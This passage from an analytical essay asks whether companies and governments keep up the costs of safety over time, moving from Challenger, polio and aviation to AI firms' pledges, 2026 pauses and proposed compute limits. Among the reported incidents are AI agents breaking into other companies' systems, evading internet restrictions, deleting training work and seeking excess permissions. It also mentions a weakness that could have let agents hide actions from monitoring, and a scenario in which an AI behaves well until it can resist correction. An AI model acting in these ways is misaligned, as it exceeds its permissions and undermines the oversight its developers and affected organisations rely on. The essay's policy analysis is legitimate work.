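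Several layers of protection make the drift harder to see. Rasmussen pointed out that when a system has redundant defences, a breach of one has no immediate visible effect. Suppose that once a month something goes wrong that three independent defences could stop, and that each fails a tenth of the time. The chance of an accident in any year is then 1.2%. If the company drops one defence to save money, the chance rises to about 11%, yet the company is more likely than not to go five years without an accident. Its managers could easily conclude that they never needed the third defence. If they then drop another, the chance of an accident within a year rises to 72%.

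The three defences may also belong to different people. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the causes included decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, crew working patterns, time pressure and which harbours the ship used. People in different departments had made these decisions, each trying to run their own part of the business cheaply, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used. Rasmussen thought official inquiries into Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl had revealed the same slow movement towards an accident under commercial pressure.

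*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift in Rasmussen's account. This shows that the account is coherent, but not that such drift is common.

Rasmussen argued that safety culture campaigns counter the drift toward unsafe work only while they continue, so they are a permanent cost. Wider safety margins may not last either, because people tend to use them up. He thought it more promising to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them practise working near it.

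The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a different kind of drift at NASA. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, when a joint in one of its booster rockets failed and killed the crew of seven. Engineers had first seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in these joints in 1981. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, judged it tolerable and kept flying, and over the years they came to accept more of it. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had followed their procedures rather than knowingly breaking rules to save time, but that what counted as acceptable had shifted. She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

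NASA's engineers, unlike the people who approve coding agents' actions, had looked at the warnings closely. But they drew the wrong conclusion from flights that returned safely despite damage. The shuttle had flown 24 successful missions before the *Challenger* disaster, and over the whole programme NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. At that rate, 24 flights in a row without a loss had about a 70% chance, so the record was poor evidence that the shuttle was safe.

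The loss of *Challenger* and its crew of seven changed NASA's practice for less than 17 years. A presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office, and NASA flew 87 more shuttle missions without losing one. Then, in 2003, insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and damaged its wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, and NASA had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigation board saw clear similarities to *Challenger*. It found that the safety organisation still depended on the programme it was meant to check, and that caution had weakened under pressure to keep to schedule with less money.

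These histories can't show how often organisations drift, because investigators study organisations that have had accidents. They rarely study companies that cut their safety margins without having an accident, or that never cut them.

### A cost that ended and costs that continue

Smallpox vaccination was a safety cost that could end. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries could then stop vaccinating, and people could forget about smallpox without bringing it back, because no animal carries the virus and nobody was left to spread it. A small permanent cost remains, since laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples and some governments stockpile vaccine.

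Measles vaccination is a permanent cost unless the disease is eradicated. Vaccination ended continuous spread in the United States by 2000, so most young parents had never seen a case. Between the 2019–20 and 2024–25 school years, the share of American kindergarten children with both doses fell from about 95% to under 93%, and in 2025 the country had over 2,000 cases, the most in more than three decades. Success in controlling the disease probably contributed to the fall in vaccination, along with disruption from the Covid-19 pandemic and growing distrust of vaccines.

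Polio is in between, because people have been trying for decades to turn a permanent cost into a temporary one. In 2007, with cases down to about 2,000 a year worldwide, some people proposed controlling the disease instead of eradicating it. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2007), in *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis*, modelled the choice using data from the parts of India where polio persisted. They found that eradication required more intensive immunisation, and that even a small reduction in intensity could lead to large outbreaks.

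A small drop in vaccination coverage can cause a disease that was dying out to spread again. Suppose that each infected child would infect six others if nobody were immune. When 85% of children are immune, each case leads to 0.9 new ones on average, and outbreaks die out. If immunity falls to 80%, each case leads to 1.2, and after ten rounds of infection there are about six times as many new cases as at the start.

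The closer a campaign gets to success, the worse it looks as a use of money. As cases become rare, funders spend more for each remaining case they prevent, and if they react by spending less, unprotected children accumulate and the disease returns. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens found that this kind of wavering commitment leads to failure, higher total costs and many more cases. They also worked out what it would cost to give up on eradication and control the disease for 20 years:

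| Policy | Cost over 20 years, discounted | Paralysed people each year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine immunisation only | over $3.5 billion | about 200,000, in low-income countries |
| Control that keeps cases low | about $10 billion | about 1,500 |

In the Harvard Gazette's *Eradicating polio better option than control* (2007), Thompson said that controlling polio means either high costs or many cases, forever. Keeping cases low would cost an extra $6.5 billion, or at most about $1,600 for each case of paralysis prevented. Eradication would cost less than control and prevent more cases, even if finishing it took several billion dollars more. Bruce Aylward, who ran WHO's eradication programme and so had a stake in the answer, said in *Polio eradication cheaper than control* (2007) that failure to finish could paralyse up to four million children in 20 years.

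The conclusion depends on eradication being achievable, and economists have complained that studies of eradication usually treat success as certain. Governments launched the polio eradication campaign in 1988 with a target of 2000. In 2026 they are still paying for it, and the virus is still circulating. People who accept a high temporary cost to escape a permanent one may have to pay it for decades, including many quiet years when others tell them to stop. Temporary AI safety measures could face the same pressure if a few uneventful years persuaded governments that the transition window had closed.

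### Why airlines and nuclear plants stayed careful

Vigilance doesn't inevitably fade when nothing goes wrong. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight, from an accident or an attack, fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Flying became about 39 times safer while airlines competed hard on price, and safety kept improving after fatal crashes had become rare.

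Airlines learn from near misses as well as crashes. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and those who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected more than two million reports. Each describes a failure that stopped short of an accident, providing evidence of danger that successful prevention would otherwise hide. Aviation authorities use such reports to change procedures and equipment, so safety doesn't depend on frightening pilots into being more careful.

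Independence also matters. Accident investigators in the United States work for a separate agency that neither regulates nor promotes aviation, and regulators can ground every aircraft of one type. Caution weakened along with independence in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator had delegated much of the plane's safety approval to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, and the American regulator kept it out of service for 20 months.

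Nuclear power operators had a reason to police each other. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities expected that one more serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect every plant and reports its ratings to the companies' chief executives. American law adds to the incentive by making the owners of all the other reactors share the bill if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. But the law also caps the industry's total payment, which weakens the incentive to prevent the very worst accidents.

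Even with these arrangements, people became less careful. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The regulator had earlier let the owner postpone the inspection that found the hole. In Japan, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the parliament's inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster blamed collusion between the regulators and the plant's owner.

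Both industries also had occasional public disasters, which a permanently successful safety programme would not have. Nobody knows how long airlines would stay careful if planes never crashed.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

AI systems cause many minor incidents. Anthropic describes three that its classifier stopped when its own staff were using agents. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, an agent tried to shut down about two thousand running processes and delete hundreds of chips' worth of training work. In the third, an agent asked for full administrative control when it needed only permission to read billing records. AI companies also disclosed more serious incidents during 2026.

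But no system as established as aviation's collects such reports from every company and turns them into rules. Companies largely decide which near misses to publish, and have commercial reasons to leave some out. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that telling users about incidents won't be enough. Somebody also has to change the tools, as aviation authorities change cockpits and procedures.

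Small failures are also useful only if they resemble large ones. An engine fault on one flight is good evidence about the same engine on the next, and airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades. Developers replace their AI models within months, so a safe year with one model is weaker evidence about its successor. In the loss-of-control scenarios that worry Carlsmith and others, a capable AI might also behave well until it could resist correction, leaving few small failures to learn from. The incidents so far may mean that there will be warnings before a disaster, or only that today's systems are bad at hiding their mistakes.

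The pace of change makes regulation harder. Rasmussen noted that American regulators typically took six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, so for workplaces they relied on employers' general duty to keep employees free from recognised hazards. A general duty can keep up with new technology, but someone outside the company still has to check that it is being met. No US agency certifies AI models before release the way the aviation regulator certifies aircraft. Testing by outside companies is a partial substitute. Outside companies ran several of Anthropic's tests of auto mode, and one kept its final set of attacks secret from Anthropic, but Anthropic paid for the work and published the results itself.

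Liability works for the damage an AI agent does to a customer's files, because the customer can sue. It weakens as the harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it is worth, and it fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. A rule like the nuclear industry's could cover part of the gap by making every developer share the cost of one developer's disaster. Developers would then have a financial reason to watch each other before anything went wrong, at least for disasters that the courts and the companies would survive.

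## What AI companies have kept paying for, and what they have dropped

Competition and fading vigilance should both lead companies to drop safety costs, and we can now compare that prediction with the leading AI companies' short record. Before the summer of 2026, few AI accidents had made headlines, and these companies broke or weakened some of their largest promises. After a series of accidents that summer, several of them stopped valuable work for weeks at a time.

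### Promises from the quiet years

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to providing the promised 20%.

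The promise had a fixed size and an end date, which should have made it easier to keep, yet the team lasted less than eleven months. OpenAI's own products needed the same chips, so this could happen without a rival undercutting the company. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share would have shrunk as the company's total computing power grew. If that total grew tenfold over the four years, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of it by the end. Cotton-Barratt expects the required share to rise as AI approaches superintelligence.

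In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out the safeguards its most dangerous models need. The clause allows the company to relax those safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the danger had really changed, to announce any relaxation publicly and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival, but its standards could still fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

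### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability levels at which a model would need stricter safeguards, for example when it could help somebody make biological weapons. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Each pause would have ended once the safeguards were ready, but the obligation to pause had no end date.

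Anthropic dropped the obligation on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, after 29 months. Anthropic (2026) explains that three problems had combined:

- The capability levels were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
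- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had moved slowly on AI safety.
- Anthropic might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models alone. As an illustration, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that a company couldn't yet protect its models against the most capable state hackers and would probably need help from national security agencies.

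Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model needed them. But this uncertainty left the company without convincing evidence of danger to show other companies and governments, whose help it was counting on for the later stages, and that made the competition harder to escape.

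Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues more generally that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this hadn't happened yet. The company gave up the pledge before it had to bear that burden, because it expected the burden to become unsustainable.

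Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic must delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

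The first commitment amounts to using up a lead over rivals for the sake of safety. The second asks Anthropic to hold back when there is clear evidence that everyone else is doing so. Neither applies if Anthropic and one careless rival are about to build highly capable AI models at the same time. In the race models discussed in the previous sections, safety was hardest to sustain in this kind of close race. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

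Critics argue that a company's promise to bear a cost is worth little if the company can rewrite the promise when the cost approaches. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the old policy as binding. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they were inconvenient.

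The company's own version history gives this some support. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported finishing one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because the shorter interval, it said, had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer cover any sophisticated insiders. Each change was small and had a reason, which fits Rasmussen's account of how organisations drift towards their limits, but two changes are too few to establish drift.

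Anthropic kept some safety measures and added others. It still runs the safeguards it activated in May 2025, including the misuse classifiers, and promises to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do. It had found that it could sustain them alone. Version 3.0 also requires a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. The company publishes safety goals too, but it grades itself on them and doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one. In April 2026 it reported meeting two of these goals, including one to launch some ambitious security research projects. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

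An April revision also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and by the end of the year it had paused.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, gives a second reason: early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking ability. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28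 August, according to its statement *Path to Astra*.

Some of the costs that came with the pause have continued after it ended. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. Before July, it concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. In 2022, Leike thought that even a 10% cost might be prohibitive for a product in a competitive market. OpenAI is paying about twice that for part of its work, but mostly for internal work, where the cost doesn't appear in a price customers see.

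On 20 September, one of OpenAI's models got around the restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused frontier training again. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

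Training resumed on 1 October, at most eleven days after the pause began. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says the company has reserved "substantial compute" to continue these tests. OpenAI now also uses them to decide whether frontier training can proceed securely.

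OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access, using a stored copy of part of the web. It will keep this restriction until improvements in its safeguards justify wider access, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, it hasn't described those improvements. Without a stated test, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had lifted the restriction because the danger had fallen or because the restriction had become inconvenient.

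Offline training also shows how much the burden of a safeguard can depend on its design. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI reduced the burden by disconnecting its models from the internet instead of whole data centres. It was also not acting alone, because Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy.

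OpenAI also gave up a product launch. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that in late September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns.

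### Anthropic and Meta

In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test in early August. A few weeks before Zuckerberg spoke, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

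Because several leading American companies slowed down within the same few months, none fell as far behind as it would have by slowing alone. No agreement required them to slow down. Each had had a similar accident, so they all saw the danger at about the same time. A company without such an accident could have used the slowdown to catch up.

### Requests for a bounded slowdown

In July 2026, before most of these pauses, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the letter called for preparations that would let developers slow down if they needed to. Preparation costs much less than slowing down, and it would probably have to happen first, since companies can't quickly agree on a pause if they have no way to check on each other.

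Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September and asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since the summer. He argued that developers should therefore improve capabilities more slowly, to give safety work roughly an extra year or two to catch up, and should use that time well. He expected progress to still seem fast.

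In November he said that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. As of early December, the delay is still in effect.

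Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial concession because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be half of a three-month lead. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a year with six weeks taken out still contains 46 × 2 = 92 weeks of progress at the old pace, 77% more than the year before. Even this calculation overstates the loss, because other work continues while pretraining is on hold.

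The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. That is plausible, though Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. If only one company waited 60 days, its rivals would gain 60 days on it with every important new model, which is presumably why he wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait longer.

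This recommendation shows that Amodei is asking for open-ended costs as well as temporary ones. He calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", which suggests a transition that will end, and the cost of taking an extra year or two would end with it. But a waiting period recurs with each new model, and the outside evaluators he wants inside every company would have to stay for as long as the companies needed watching. He presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

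Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors reward caution, but it is some evidence against the idea that they would immediately punish a short delay. Amodei himself describes the delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

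### Paying for weeks, or paying when danger is visible

The main cases differ in how long companies meant to pay and how long they did.

| Cost | Began | Meant to last | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power for superalignment | July 2023 | Four years | Team gone in under 11 months, reportedly without the full amount |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | September 2023 | No end date | 29 months, until Anthropic rewrote the policy |
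| Anthropic's stricter misuse safeguards | May 2025 | No end date | Still running |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Summer 2026 | Until it had strengthened its controls | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's pause in frontier training | September 2026 | Until it was confident in new safeguards | At most 11 days |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring and offline training | By autumn 2026 | No end date | Still running |
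| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | November 2026 | At least six weeks | Still running |

A hopeful interpretation is that companies accept the costs of safety when they can see the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned their large promises when the danger was mostly theoretical, and after July 2026 both accepted costs that no law required. If small AI accidents keep happening, as they do in aviation, they could keep the danger visible enough for companies to continue accepting these costs.

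A less hopeful reading is that companies accept a few weeks of delay, and only after an accident. OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents and ended quickly. Even Anthropic's six weeks is about 12% of one extra year and 6% of two. A company that waits for an accident before slowing down will act too late if the first serious one is a catastrophe.

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence against this second reading, because Amodei says that no incident caused it. But it followed four months of publicised accidents across the industry, several involving Anthropic's own models, so it doesn't show what the company would do after a quiet year. The misuse classifiers are better evidence that a company can keep up a safety measure without an accident to prompt it. Anthropic has run them as a precaution for a year and a half, but they have become cheap. Nobody has yet seen a company keep up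 an expensive safety measure through a long quiet period.

The length of a pause may also matter less than whether the safeguards installed during it stay in place. OpenAI's wider monitoring, continuing tests and offline training all outlasted its pauses, and the hopeful reading fits these measures better. But they are only months old, and NASA stayed more careful for years after *Challenger* before the loss of *Columbia* showed how far its caution had slipped.

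Competition explains the broken promises better than fading vigilance. Anthropic named its rivals as a reason, OpenAI wrote them into its policy, and chips that the superalignment team could have used went to other work. The costly safeguards are so new that vigilance has had little time to fade. Any decline should become easier to see if 2027 passes without a serious incident, because the people who accept a 20% overhead for monitoring will then have to explain what it prevented.

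### How much outsiders can check

Most of this record comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, decides what counts as a pause when it announces one. In August it suspended one kind of training on one group of models while continuing smaller training runs and evaluations. Nobody outside the company knows how much faster it would have moved without the pause, or whether some of the work would have waited anyway for computing power or staff. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, but that figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were.

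Companies sometimes report their own failures. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they might have underestimated it. But OpenAI didn't announce that it had failed to give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Former employees and a journalist revealed this, so there may be other broken promises that no one has reported.

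Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes has and sometimes hasn't, and that circumstances sometimes forced its decision in ways outsiders couldn't easily see. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a voluntary sacrifice from an unavoidable delay.

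Outside evaluators have begun to fill the gap. METR based its estimate of Anthropic's speed on internal data and interviews, which are much better evidence than a press release. In a pilot earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published in October.

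Disclosure can also be slow. In September 2026, Google acknowledged, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. If a break-in at three other companies can stay out of public view for four months, so could a decision to resume training early or switch off an expensive monitor.

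## Whether governments can keep limits on AI in place

A government, unlike a company, can impose the same limits on every developer in its country, and governments acting together could impose them worldwide. They would have to keep the limits in place for as long as the danger lasted, which in some proposals means decades.

Most proposals limit computing power, because outsiders can see it more easily than any other part of AI development. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and a few factories make almost all of the best ones. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that shares his pessimism about superintelligence. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily see improvements in algorithms, which let a developer train an equally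 capable model with fewer chips.

### How a fixed limit weakens

Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. Suppose the leading developer pauses while a secret project carries on with a tenth as much computing power. The project catches up when its algorithms have become ten times as efficient, which takes a little over three halvings. If the halving time is *h* months and the project has a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power, catching up takes

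*h* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

If the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability halves every eight months, a project with 10% of the leader's computing power would be about 27 months behind, and one with 1% would be about 53 months behind. Inspectors who found and shut down nine-tenths of a secret project's chips would therefore delay it by about 27 months.

Nobody knows precisely how fast efficiency improves. The 2024 estimate had a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and Barnett cites published estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

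| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Catch-up time with 10% | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the 2024 interval | 1.8 times | 47 months | 93 months |
| Central 2024 estimate | 2.8 times | 27 months | 53 months |
| Fast end of the 2024 interval | 5.3 times | 17 months | 33 months |
| An estimate from December 2025 | 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| Highest estimate Barnett cites | 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

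These figures are for a secret project that starts with algorithms as good as the leader's and never gets more chips. A project that started a year behind would need an extra year, and one that kept smuggling in chips would need less time.

A pause might also slow the improvement in algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), computing power for experiments is the only bottleneck, so less of it means slower progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations, counts how many a developer could have made under various caps on computing power, and concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically. But experiments are getting bigger. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will use about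 1,000 high-end chips, and caps at that level might slow progress.

Progress could also speed up, for instance if AI systems took over the research. A single invention can also bring a large gain, as when the Transformer design cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Developers can also make a model more capable without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways: using more computing power when the model answers, training a small model to imitate a large one, and giving an existing model extra training, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally. A limit on training runs doesn't cover these methods unless the people who wrote it foresaw them.

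### What a lasting limit would have to cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out MIRI's draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years of continuous running to do 10²⁴ operations.

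These numbers would have to fall over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the number of chips needed for dangerous training falls by the same factor. The limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. At a sixfold yearly gain, the limit would reach one chip in about a year and a half. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough for dangerous training, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those or that it would be right to try.

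Regulators can delay the point at which the threshold reaches home computers by starting with a wide margin. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored computing power has to grow over time or be large from the beginning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a panel of experts should meet regularly to revise the limits. These revisions can keep the threshold up to date, but it will still eventually reach home computers.

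Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research itself, though they dislike the idea. Their draft would ban work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips or on ways of making chips that nobody can track. Under the full text of the draft *International Agreement* (2025), international staff would check compliance by interviewing people who used to do the banned research, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations.

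The number of people to watch depends on how broadly governments define the danger. By the draft's estimate, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could probably keep track of the AI companies' technical staff, but they might have to watch the millions with basic knowledge if a new approach needed only a few clever people and common hardware. Barnett adds that tracking human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

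Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor the chips that run models as well as those that train them, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of the model is gone. It may take 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it, and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the best openly available models fit into about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, and he warns that they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

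Any of these rules could fail if a country secretly broke it. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection of this kind goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. The proposal also relies on other protections, including spy agencies, satellite pictures, and asylum for whistleblowers.

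Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that rivals could never verify even a narrow pause, because nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. His argument is strong for algorithms but weaker for chips, which governments can find and count as long as they are in large data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites although they deeply distrusted each other.

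### Surveillance, power and secrets

Enforcing the limits has drawbacks of its own, and some grow with time. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views here, thinks a surveillance system able to rule out secret AI research around the world would be extremely frightening. He considers it much worse than monitoring chips, which already worries him somewhat.

He also worries that international limits would concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve a technology without controlling it, as the American aviation regulator does when it certifies planes. Rival countries have no neutral regulator they all trust, so governments might merge all advanced AI work into one project, or one country might impose the limits on everybody else. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of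 superintelligence.

Carlsmith mentions ending a treaty on a set date as one way to keep its institutions from entrenching themselves. But if countries know the end date, the treaty could collapse before then, as cooperation can in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times.

The lack of a neutral regulator also makes it hard to approve safe projects. Suppose an American company wants to train a more capable model and has to show an international body that it can do so safely. Its evidence may include valuable secrets about its algorithms. If some of the body's staff are Chinese, or secretly work for China, the American government will expect the secrets to leak. China's government would likewise fear leaks to the United States. A leak could also shorten the pause. If the company's algorithms were four times as efficient as those of a hidden project, stealing them would halve the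 computing power the project needs twice over, putting it 16 months ahead.

Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their algorithms, but the leading country would then give up its lead. They could also refuse to approve anything, but then the pause could not end safely. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems might one day check the evidence without revealing it.

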